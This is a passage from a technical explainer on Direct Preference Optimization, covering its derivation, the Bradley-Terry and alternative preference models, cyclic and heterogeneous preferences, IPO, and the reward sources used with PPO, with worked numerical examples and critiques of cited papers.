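| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 | 0.45 |
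| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 | −0.55 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 | −1.55 |

The fourth column sums to $Z=1.733$, and the objective at the optimum is $\log Z$, about 0.55. The reference policy scores 0.30. Always answering A gets the full reward of 1 minus a KL penalty of $\log 2$, for a score of 0.31.

### From a policy back to its reward

Read in the other direction, the same formula says which reward a policy is optimal for:

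$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term is the implicit reward, shown for the three responses in the last column of the table. Every entry is 0.55 below the original reward because $\log Z$ is missing, but the gaps between neighbouring responses are still exactly 1.

$Z(x)$ is hard to compute because it sums over every response the model could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and even estimating the sum by sampling takes a lot of computation. A developer with a trained reward model therefore can't compute $\pi^*$ directly, and uses PPO to approach it instead. According to Rafailov and colleagues, PPO also has to handle a term like $Z(x)$. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the reward would make PPO's updates less noisy without changing the optimum, and a learned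 value network can approximate this term.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that an unrestricted policy can express any Bradley-Terry preferences that an unrestricted reward model can, so writing rewards in terms of policies doesn't in itself limit the preferences DPO can learn. Two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt imply the same Bradley-Terry preferences and the same optimal policy. In each set of equivalent reward functions, exactly one equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for some policy, namely the one whose partition function is 1. In the example, that function gives A, B and C rewards of 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55. The proof requires the reference policy to give every response a positive probability, which language models normally do, although the probability may be tiny.

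### Putting the reward into the Bradley-Terry model

Nothing so far connects rewards to people's choices. The Bradley-Terry model provides the connection, $P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$, and replacing both rewards with the formula above gives

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right).$$

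Both rewards contain $\beta\log Z(x)$ because the two responses answer the same prompt, so the term cancels in their difference. If annotators compared answers to different prompts, each reward would have a different $Z$ term and the terms would not cancel.

Because the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is unknown, DPO replaces it with the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ and chooses $\theta$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the average negative log probability of the labels, which is the DPO loss. The loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(d)$ over the stored pairs, where $d$ is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the other, both computed from $\pi_\theta$.

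The example also works from the labels upwards. Suppose many annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. They prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73%, and A to C 88%. If people prefer one response with probability $p$ and its implicit reward is higher by $d$, the average loss on that pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(d)=p$. So DPO sets the gap equal to the log-odds of the preference. In terms of probabilities, as Chen and colleagues write it in their work on ties,

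$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y'\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The odds that A is preferred to B are 2.72 to 1, and the reference policy makes A 1.67 times as likely as B, so the trained policy should make A 4.53 times as likely as B. The same calculation makes B 4.08 times as likely as C. Since the three probabilities must sum to 1, these ratios give 0.784 for A, 0.173 for B and 0.042 for C. DPO reaches the RLHF optimum using only the labels and the reference policy, without computing a reward or $Z$.

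The labels for A against C imply a ratio of 18.5, which these probabilities already have. The ratios are consistent because log-odds add across pairs under the Bradley-Terry model. When real preferences break that rule, the labels for different pairs imply incompatible ratios, and DPO can only fit a compromise between them.

*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the gradient of the DPO loss is zero at the RLHF optimum, whichever distribution the response pairs came from. The paper leaves open whether this point is a global minimum. It is one if there are enough labels to show the true preferences, because the loss on every pair is then as low as possible.

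### What the gradient does

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. The difference between the two gradients is the direction that makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. The logistic term in front is a weight, and it equals the probability that the current policy assigns to the opposite label. It is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training. Once the implicit rewards favour the right response by 3 points it falls to 0.05, and if they favour the wrong one by 3 points it is 0.95. (One appendix of the DPO paper prints the two responses in this weight the wrong way round, but the main text has it right.)

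The reference policy is frozen, so it affects an update only through the weight. The Bradley-Terry model also acts only through the weight, by determining its shape. The weight also makes training stop in the right place. In the example, 73% of the labels on A and B push A up and 27% push it down. Without a weight, the net push would always favour A, and A's advantage would grow forever. The weight makes the two pushes balance when $0.73\,\sigma(-d)=0.27\,\sigma(d)$, which happens at a gap of $d=1$.

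Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, an unweighted method that raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The resulting model soon gets stuck repeating the word "when" in both of the Reddit summaries they print.

The weight depends on the preference model. Under Thurstone's model, which assumes that annotators' errors follow a normal distribution, a pair that the policy gets wrong by 3 points has a weight of about 3.3 instead of 0.95, and the weight keeps growing with the error. A badly mislabelled pair would therefore have a much larger effect on the policy than it does in DPO.

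### Which step needs which assumption

| Step | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Solving for the optimal policy | a KL penalty, and freedom to choose any distribution over responses |
| Writing the reward in terms of the policy | a reference policy that gives every response some probability |
| Cancelling $Z(x)$ | preferences that depend only on the difference between two rewards |
| Using the logistic function | the Bradley-Terry model |
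| Fitting the trained policy to labels | a network able to represent the optimal policy, and data that cover the responses |

The solution for $\pi^*$ assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses, but training searches only the policies that one network can represent. If $\pi^*$ isn't among them, DPO and RLHF may produce different policies, even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right.

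Labels determine only the probability ratios between responses that comparisons connect, directly or through a chain. In the example, comparing A with B and B with C is enough to fix all three probabilities. If C never appears in the data, the labels still determine that A is 4.53 times as likely as B, but the loss is the same whether C's probability is 4% or 50%.

### Other models of preference

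$Z(x)$ cancels whenever preferences depend only on reward differences, so the same derivation works for other preference models with this property. Chen and colleagues note that the formula for the reward gap comes from the KL-regularised objective and does not assume the Bradley-Terry model.

Rafailov and colleagues themselves derive a version for rankings, based on the Plackett-Luce model. In this model a person ranks $K$ responses by picking the best, then the best of those left, and so on, each time with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. If the responses are numbered in the order the person ranked them, the ranking has probability

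$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

If responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the Plackett-Luce model predicts that a person will rank them in that order about 49% of the time. Every reward contains the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so this term cancels from each fraction in the model's formula, and the policy can learn directly from a whole ranking. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) extends this to partial orders, which leave some responses unranked against each other, and recovers the DPO loss when a group contains just two responses. Plackett-Luce makes better use of rankings like those that InstructGPT's contractors produced, but it is no less restrictive than Bradley-Terry, because it still gives each response a single score and is identical to Bradley-Terry when there are two responses.

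Ties need a little more work. Chen and colleagues put DPO's reward gap into Rao and Kupper's model and into Davidson's. In the Rao-Kupper version, the loss on a clear win becomes $-\log\sigma(d-\alpha)$, with the tie threshold $\alpha$ set to $\log 3$, about 1.1. The loss on a tie is, up to a constant,

$$-\log\sigma(d-\alpha)-\log\sigma(-d-\alpha),$$

which is lowest at $d=0$. A tied pair therefore pulls the two implicit rewards together, whereas ordinary DPO always pushes them apart in the direction of the label.

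They tested this on two translation tasks and on summarising Reddit posts. Adding near-tied pairs to ordinary DPO's data, with one response marked as the winner, made its results worse at almost every distance from the reference policy. Adding the same pairs, marked as ties, did not cause this decline with the two new losses. Tied pairs also kept policies closer to the reference policy, even in ordinary DPO. This is probably because a preference of 50% has odds of 1, so under the formula for the ratio of probabilities, the ideal policy keeps the reference policy's ratio between the two responses.

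Annotators can also say how much better one response is. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) treats the gap between two ratings as the true reward gap plus normally distributed noise, which adds a squared-error term to the DPO loss. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) describes a generalised Bradley-Terry model in which a comparison can take any value from −1 to 1. The ordinary model is the special case that allows only −1 and 1.

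Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, go further and start from axioms about how people choose. The main one concerns consistency in the strength of preferences. If people prefer A to B at least as strongly as D to E, and B to C at least as strongly as E to F, they must prefer A to C at least as strongly as D to F. Annotators may also decline to choose. From axioms of this kind the paper derives

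$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=F\big(u(x,y)-u(x,y')\big),$$

where $u$ gives each response a utility and $F$ is any strictly increasing function with $F(z)+F(-z)\le 1$. Whatever is missing from 1 is the probability that the annotator abstains. The paper also replaces the KL penalty with a broader class of divergences, and the unknown constant still cancels.

This covers some preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can't, such as the pooled 73%, 73% and 75% from the earlier example, where half the annotators were indifferent. The function $F(d)=\tfrac14+\tfrac12\sigma(d)$ fits them exactly. A developer who knew that half the annotators were choosing at random could use this $F$ in place of the logistic function and recover the scores of the half who cared. Majority preferences that run in a circle still don't fit, because each response still has a single score, and scores always put the responses in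 order.

Zhou and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that a designer can ignore the model of human choice altogether. Their main theorem is that, for any strictly increasing loss function and any choice model of this form, there is a proper loss that combines the two. (A loss is proper if predicting the true probability gives the lowest loss on average.) The theorem has less bearing on DPO than it may seem to, because a proper loss has one part for each outcome and the theorem allows the two parts to have quite different shapes, while DPO applies the same function whichever response wins.

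The choice of preference model still affects which policy DPO learns. Ordinary DPO fits log-odds, so if annotators' errors follow Thurstone's normal distribution and each pair is fitted separately, DPO estimates a true gap of 1 as 1.67 and a true gap of 2 as 3.76. The second gap is now more than twice the first, and changing $\beta$ can't correct this. The paper's experiment is also largely inconclusive. It compares one new loss with an exponential loss, not with DPO's own, on a 2-billion-parameter model, and the new loss won 54.5%, 53.0% and 44.6% of comparisons at three settings.

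### Must the optimum rank the preferred response first?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the derivation also implicitly assumes that the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. According to their theorem, DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this holds for every pair in the data.

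The condition can certainly fail. From the formula for $\pi^*$,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta},$$

so a reference policy that strongly favours the worse response can outweigh the reward. Suppose the reference policy gives A a probability of 10% and B 90%, the rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta=1$. The RLHF optimum is then 23% for A and 77% for B, although people prefer A 73% of the time.

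DPO's derivation holds whichever response the optimum ranks first, because the substitution is an identity. The implicit rewards at this optimum are 0.84 for A and −0.16 for B. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 73%, the same preference that generated the labels. The average DPO loss is 0.58 at this policy, compared with 0.69 at the reference policy and 0.70 at a policy that gives A and B equal probabilities. Moving on to a policy that ranks A first would not reduce the loss.

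Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that the algebra holds either way. They object that DPO's loss pushes the preferred response up without limit, while the RLHF optimum is fixed. They try to prove this by starting from the RLHF optimum, raising A's probability a little, and showing that the loss falls. But the proof counts only the labels that favour A. Under the Bradley-Terry model 27% of labels favour B, and including those labels makes the loss rise.

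If the data contain only one label for the pair, the objection is correct, and DPO will keep widening the gap. But the argument doesn't use the ranking, so the same is true when the RLHF optimum ranks A first. By this argument, DPO and RLHF would never agree, which contradicts the other half of the theorem. The paper's formula for DPO's optimum, given in a later proof, is also the same as the one for RLHF.

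So I​ think the condition is about the quality of the optimum that the two methods share, and not about whether they share it.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also favours the worse response in these cases, but they call this an optimal trade-off in RLHF and a pathology in DPO.

The worry about quality is fair, because the model in the example still answers B three times out of four after training on people who mostly prefer A. A smaller KL penalty or a better reference policy would help. With $\beta=0.25$, the optimal policy answers A 86% of the time. Both remedies apply to PPO as much as to DPO.

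It is harder to say how common the problem is. Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta=0.1$. In their data, the reward term in the formula averages only 0.20, while the reference policy's log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 47. Whether a pair violates the condition therefore depends almost entirely on which response is more probable under the reference policy. A response's probability is a product over its tokens, so longer responses tend to have lower probabilities, and some of these violations may reflect length more than any preference for bad answers.

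Their fix, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards ranking the preferred response first. This term becomes a margin in the DPO loss. Starting from the ordinary model, CPO had a length-corrected win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat responses, against DPO's 25.1%. The researchers then deliberately damaged the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data. CPO then scored between 24% and 28%, and DPO between 15% and 17%. This is good evidence that DPO performs worse with a poor reference policy and that a margin helps. But the comparison doesn't include PPO trained from the same damaged policies, so it can't show that RLHF would have done better than DPO.

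## What does DPO learn when preferences do not fit the model?

If no set of scores reproduces people's preferences, the DPO loss still has a lowest point, at the closest fit that the Bradley-Terry model allows. Pukdee and colleagues work out what "closest" means. For two responses, let $p$ be the share of their comparisons that the first one wins, and let $q=\sigma(d)$ be the share that a score gap of $d$ predicts. Apart from a constant, the loss is the average, over all comparisons in the data, of

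$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is the KL divergence between the actual preference and the predicted one. Because the average runs over comparisons, a pair that annotators compared 1,000 times counts ten times as much as one they compared 100 times.

The slope of this expression with respect to the gap is $q-p$. At the closest fit, these slopes cancel for each response, so the scores correctly predict every response's total number of wins, even if they get individual pairs wrong. When annotators compare all pairs equally often, a response with more wins therefore has a higher score.

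In the earlier example where half the annotators were indifferent, people preferred A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% and A to C 75%. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the closest Bradley-Terry fit predicts 67%, 67% and 80%. The fit ranks the responses correctly but makes the reward gap between A and C too wide, and DPO divides reward gaps by $\beta$ when it turns them into response probabilities. With $\beta=0.1$, the ratio of A's probability to C's is about 26 times as large as the labels for that pair imply.

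DPO has the same loss as a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same pairs, so both have the same closest fit. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO's optimum is also the RLHF optimum for that reward model, whether or not the preferences fit Bradley-Terry. Their proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution and that the best-fitting scores are finite.

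### A cycle of preferences

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score, as in the earlier example of Condorcet's paradox. To give them equal implicit rewards, the policy must multiply every reference probability by the same factor, which has to be 1 because the probabilities must sum to 1. DPO therefore leaves the reference policy unchanged, even though people clearly prefer one response in every pair.

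If the data contain no comparisons of C with A, scores can exactly match the 4 to 1 odds in the other two pairs. Those scores imply odds of 16 to 1 for A over C. The model therefore ranks A first and C last and predicts that 94% of people prefer A to C, although 80% prefer C to A. The training loss does not reveal this error, because the model fits the pairs in the data perfectly.

The table shows what happens between these two extremes if the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third.

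| Comparisons of C with A, relative to each other pair | Predicted preference for A over C (true value 20%) | Policy's probability of A, $\beta=1$ | Policy's probability of A, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| half as many | 65% | 44% | 95% |
| one tenth as many | 88% | 67% | over 99.9% |
| none | 94% | 76% | over 99.9% |

When $\beta$ is small, a modest imbalance in which pairs annotators saw is enough to decide the outcome. If the preferences fitted the Bradley-Terry model, all four rows would give the same scores, and the number of comparisons would affect only how precisely those scores could be estimated. An explicit reward model fails in the same way, since it would also rank A first when the comparisons of C with A are missing.

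### Measuring the misfit with triangle-curl

Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences are from meeting the condition that log-odds sum to zero around every triangle of responses. Let $f^*(x,y,y')$ be the true log-odds that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. The curl of a triangle of responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ is

$$f^*(x,a,b)+f^*(x,b,c)+f^*(x,c,a),$$

and the *triangle-curl* $\mathcal{I}(f^*)$ is the average of its square when the three responses are independent draws from the distribution that supplied the training responses. It is zero exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model.

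Their main theorem concerns the excess loss, which is the loss of the best available scores minus the loss of a predictor that knows every true preference. The excess is at most

$$\tfrac18\,(\text{approximation error})+\tfrac1{24}\,\mathcal{I}(f^*).$$

The approximation error comes from the network's limited ability to represent the ideal scores. To get the second term, Wills and colleagues give each response a score equal to its average log-odds against a random alternative. These scores are the least-squares fit to the log-odds, and they leave an average squared error of $\mathcal{I}(f^*)/3$. Because the logistic loss has bounded curvature, the excess loss is at most one eighth of the squared error, which makes the second term $\mathcal{I}(f^*)/24$.

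In the 80% cycle, each log-odds is $\log 4$, so the sum around the triangle is about 4.16 and its square is 17.3. If the three responses are equally likely, three random draws are all different 2/9 of the time, and a triangle with a repeated response has a curl of zero, so the triangle-curl is $17.3 \times 2/9 \approx 3.84$. This gives a bound of 0.160, which is fairly close to the actual excess loss of 0.128. The bound becomes much looser as preferences get stronger. For a cycle of 99% preferences, the bound is 1.76 and the actual excess loss is 0.42.

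The excess loss also has a lower bound of $\delta^2\mathcal{I}(f^*)/6$ if every true and predicted preference lies strictly between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. In the cycle, $\delta$ can be almost 0.2, which gives a bound of about 0.026. This is only a fifth of the actual excess, but it shows that some excess loss is unavoidable. The predictions meet the condition only if the scores are limited in size, so Wills and colleagues prove the lower bound for networks whose scores they clip to a fixed range.

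A larger network reduces only the approximation error, which approaches zero as the network gets deeper and wider. The triangle-curl depends on people's preferences and on which responses the data contain, so neither a larger network nor more data reduces it. The same applies to an explicit reward model, because the theorem applies to scores regardless of where they come from.

The theorem is about predicting preferences, not the quality of the policy's text. Wills and colleagues connect the loss to a measure of accuracy, which is how often training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. This measure can improve even when both responses become less likely.

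When the model does not fit, a lower loss can even come with lower accuracy. In the cycle, equal scores give 50% accuracy, the same as a coin flip. Ranking the responses A, B, C has a higher loss, but it would be right 80%, 80% and 20% of the time on the three pairs, or 60% on average. Wills and colleagues prove that the lowest loss gives the highest accuracy only for a predictor that can treat each pair separately, which a set of scores cannot do.

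### Preferences that are certain

The theorem excludes preferences of exactly 0% or 100%, which require an infinite gap between two scores. Azar and colleagues examine the case where everyone prefers A to B. The optimal policy then gives B a probability of zero for any value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty no longer affects that pair.

A few annotators often agree unanimously on a pair even though people in general rarely would. If people prefer A 80% of the time and three annotators label the pair, all three choose A about half the time. Most preference data have only one label per pair, which makes every preference look certain.

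Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the way DPO and RLHF value preferences, and propose a more general objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big].$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy that generated the responses in the data, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the optimum is the same as for DPO and RLHF. Log-odds rise steeply near certainty. Raising a preference from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3.

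Their alternative, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), sets $\Psi(p)=p$. A response's reward is then its average chance of beating a response from $\mu$, which is never more than 1, so the KL penalty always has something finite to weigh against. Like DPO, IPO trains directly on stored pairs, but with a squared loss:

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

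With $\beta=0.1$, IPO's target for $h$ is 5. Training raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other's by a factor of 148, and the loss increases if the policy goes any further. DPO has no such stopping point when all the labels agree. If the labels for a pair split 80% to 20%, the ideal factor is about 20 under IPO and about a million under DPO.

Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on toy problems with no prompts and three or four possible actions. In the first, action a beat b, a beat c, and b beat c, once each. DPO's probability for a went to 1 at every value of $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when $\beta$ was large. They also report that the probability of an action that never wins goes to zero under DPO but not under IPO. The data set they print for this second test can't be the right one, since with only a beating b and b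 beating a, neither loss depends on the third action.

The last problem has four actions. The first three form a cycle, in which the first beats the second 99% of the time. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, IPO picked the fourth action and DPO picked the first, which the paper attributes to the 99% win. DPO should not pick the first action if it was trained on all pairs equally often and training converged, because it would then rank actions by how often they win. If an action's comparison with itself counts as half a win, the fourth action wins 69% of the time and the first only 50%. The result probably reflects which pairs DPO was trained on or how long it was trained.

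IPO avoids the infinite gap, but it still gives each response a single number. In the 80% cycle it leaves the reference policy unchanged, and without the comparisons of C with A it ranks A first, as DPO does.

There is little evidence that IPO helps much in practice. In *BPO*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on pairs chosen by whether the final answer was correct. These labels are certain, so the setting ought to suit IPO. IPO averaged 43.1% over five benchmarks and DPO 41.0%, but the same base model with only supervised fine-tuning scored 44.4%. Both methods were baselines for the paper's own method, which scored 46.7%, and on one benchmark IPO got three answers right and DPO two. OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Dicta-LM 3.0 all used DPO, although their recipes came out after IPO.

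In principle, a Bradley-Terry reward model has the same problem, since its ideal scores are also infinite. In practice, according to Azar and colleagues, developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and its scores stay moderate. PPO then weighs those scores against the full KL penalty. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it has to rely on other measures, such as early stopping. This is a plausible reason for PPO to be more robust, but Azar and colleagues don't test it, because their experiments don't include PPO.

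### Annotators who want different things

IPO is designed to maximise a response's average win rate, which voting theory calls the *Borda count*. DPO was not designed around this average, but its scores rank responses by it when annotators compare all pairs equally often. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this result for Bradley-Terry reward models, assuming unlimited data and scores that can take any value. The paper applies it to "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but is not shown to the model, such as who the annotator was. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to DPO.

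*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count may fail to rank first an option that beats every other option head to head. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so its average win rate is 70%, against 60% for A. The closest Bradley-Terry fit therefore puts B first and predicts that 58% prefer it to A. With $\beta=0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, DPO makes B about 21 times as likely as A, even though 60% of annotators prefer A and the preferences contain no cycle. The majority also has a reason to lie, since A would come first if they claimed to prefer C to B.

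Win rates are also a poor measure of how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for university admissions advice whose users are mostly school students from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so answers that mention it lose most comparisons. But the few who need the information benefit so much that including it raises the average benefit across all users. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank answers by average benefit from pooled comparisons alone, so replacing the Bradley-Terry model would not solve this. They also note that giving less weight to extreme preferences is sometimes good, because a group with extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

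In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one group strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium length. Average reward favours long and short equally, while the Borda count favours medium. They describe this as DPO promoting mediocrity, but the effect on the policy is small. Medium wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative, and even with $\beta=0.1$, DPO raises its likelihood relative to theirs by just 14% over the reference policy. The larger failure is that DPO barely changes the policy, whereas maximising average reward would make long and short summaries 28 times as likely relative to medium ones.

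The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the data contain. In another of their examples, two groups disagree about which of two responses is better. Increasing a third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the first two, even with unlimited data. In a Pew Research Center survey, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The answer with the highest Borda count was one that none of the three political groups liked best, and a moderate change in how often each alternative appeared also changed the winner.

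An experiment with explicit reward models shows how hidden context can matter for safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a data set in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one.

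| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that the range can reflect disagreement between the two criteria. Judging each answer by the low end of its range cut the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, and helpfulness accuracy was 66.2%. They didn't train a policy on any of these scores, so the figures describe only what a policy would have an incentive to do.

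The disagreement a model has to reconcile depends on which responses it can tell apart. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the excess loss exactly into two parts. The *embedding loss* arises when the network represents different responses identically and so has to give them the same score. The *agreement cost* arises when no scores can fit the preferences between the responses it does distinguish. In the 80% cycle, a network that distinguishes all three responses has an agreement cost of 0.128 and no embedding loss. If it cannot tell A from C, the merged response beats B half the time, so the cycle disappears, the agreement cost falls to zero and the embedding loss rises to 0.128.

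Dong and colleagues measured the embedding loss and the agreement cost on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot answers. As the representations became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, both for explicit reward models and for DPO's implicit rewards. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, so they conclude that a more detailed representation can make the fit worse.

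That conclusion is too strong. In their set-up, a more detailed representation keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one, so a model can ignore the extra detail and reproduce the coarser model's scores. Adding detail therefore cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. Where the measured total did rise, it was probably because the scores were not the best available. In the DPO tests, for instance, the researchers averaged one policy's implicit rewards over groups of responses, without retraining the policy for each representation.

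## Does PPO avoid the Bradley-Terry assumption?

PPO makes no assumption about how people choose between responses. It needs a numerical reward for each response the policy generates, and its update is the same wherever that reward comes from. In the usual RLHF pipeline, though, the reward comes from a model trained under the Bradley-Terry assumption, so PPO optimises scores that include any errors caused by that assumption.

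PPO as an optimiser does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, but a whole PPO pipeline avoids the assumption only if its reward comes from a source other than a Bradley-Terry model. Researchers who work on alternatives generally group DPO with standard PPO. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) lists both as unable to handle circular preferences. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the Bradley-Terry model as the foundation of both.

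Generating new responses during PPO doesn't correct the reward model. In the earlier 80% cycle, if the data contain no comparisons of C with A, the reward model gives C the lowest score. Even if the policy generates C thousands of times, C gets that low score every time, because nobody asks people about C again.

### Scores from other sources

The cleanest way to avoid the assumption is RLVR, which uses a program instead of preferences to judge each response. However, most requests can't be checked this way, and the reward ignores anything the program doesn't test, such as whether code is readable. A pass-or-fail reward can also provide very little information. For example, if all 64 responses in a GRPO group fail, each response's reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

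Annotators can also rate each response on a scale, and a network can learn to predict the rating by regression. Pooling annotators does less harm here, because their ratings average to a single score for each response. In the earlier example, half the annotators scored A, B and C as 3, 0 and −3 and the other half were indifferent. If the indifferent half rate everything 0, the average ratings are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, which one score per response represents exactly. But with ratings, unlike comparisons, an annotator who uses the whole of a ten-point scale has more influence than one who stays between 6 and 8, even if both care equally.

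Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, and they propose a third source of reward on that basis. They split up each preference pair, label one response "won" and the other "lost", and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single response. They use the classifier's log-odds as the reward. If each response is paired with random opponents, this estimates the log-odds of its average win rate, so it ranks responses by their Borda count.

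The classifier can still get the sizes of the gaps wrong. In the example with the indifferent half, A wins 74% of its comparisons and C wins 26%, so the classifier scores them 2.07 apart. The log-odds of people's actual preference for A over C are 1.09, and the closest Bradley-Terry fit puts the gap at about 1.4. Overstating the gap doesn't affect which response is picked as the best of a batch, but in PPO it would move the policy too far.

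Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six base language models and two data sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each reward model chose the best of 500 responses, and a separate "golden" reward model, which had also supplied the training labels, scored the choice. The classifiers generally did better, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

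This is weaker evidence against Bradley-Terry than it looks. The researchers simulated the annotators' errors with a logistic function of the difference between golden scores, so the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The classifiers must have performed better for some other reason, such as being less sensitive to noisy labels. The researchers also didn't use PPO, because training a policy for each run would have taken far too much computation.

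The same experiments suggest that an explicit reward model has the advantage of being able to learn from comparisons between answers to different prompts. These comparisons produced better reward models than comparisons between answers to the same prompt, especially when the two answers to a prompt were similar in quality. DPO's loss cannot use such pairs without modification, because the partition functions of two different prompts do not cancel. These comparisons might be harder for human annotators than for the golden reward model used in the experiments.

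### Win rate against a fixed opponent

A reward can also be the probability that people prefer a response to one from a fixed model, such as the SFT model. A *preference model* can estimate this probability. Unlike a reward model, it takes two responses together and predicts which one people prefer, so it can represent any pattern of preferences, including cycles.

The reward is well defined for any preferences, but it depends on the opponent. In the 80% cycle, if the opponent always answers B, A wins 80% of the time, B 50% and C 20%. With no KL penalty, PPO would learn to always answer A, even though that policy loses 80% of the time to one that always answers C.

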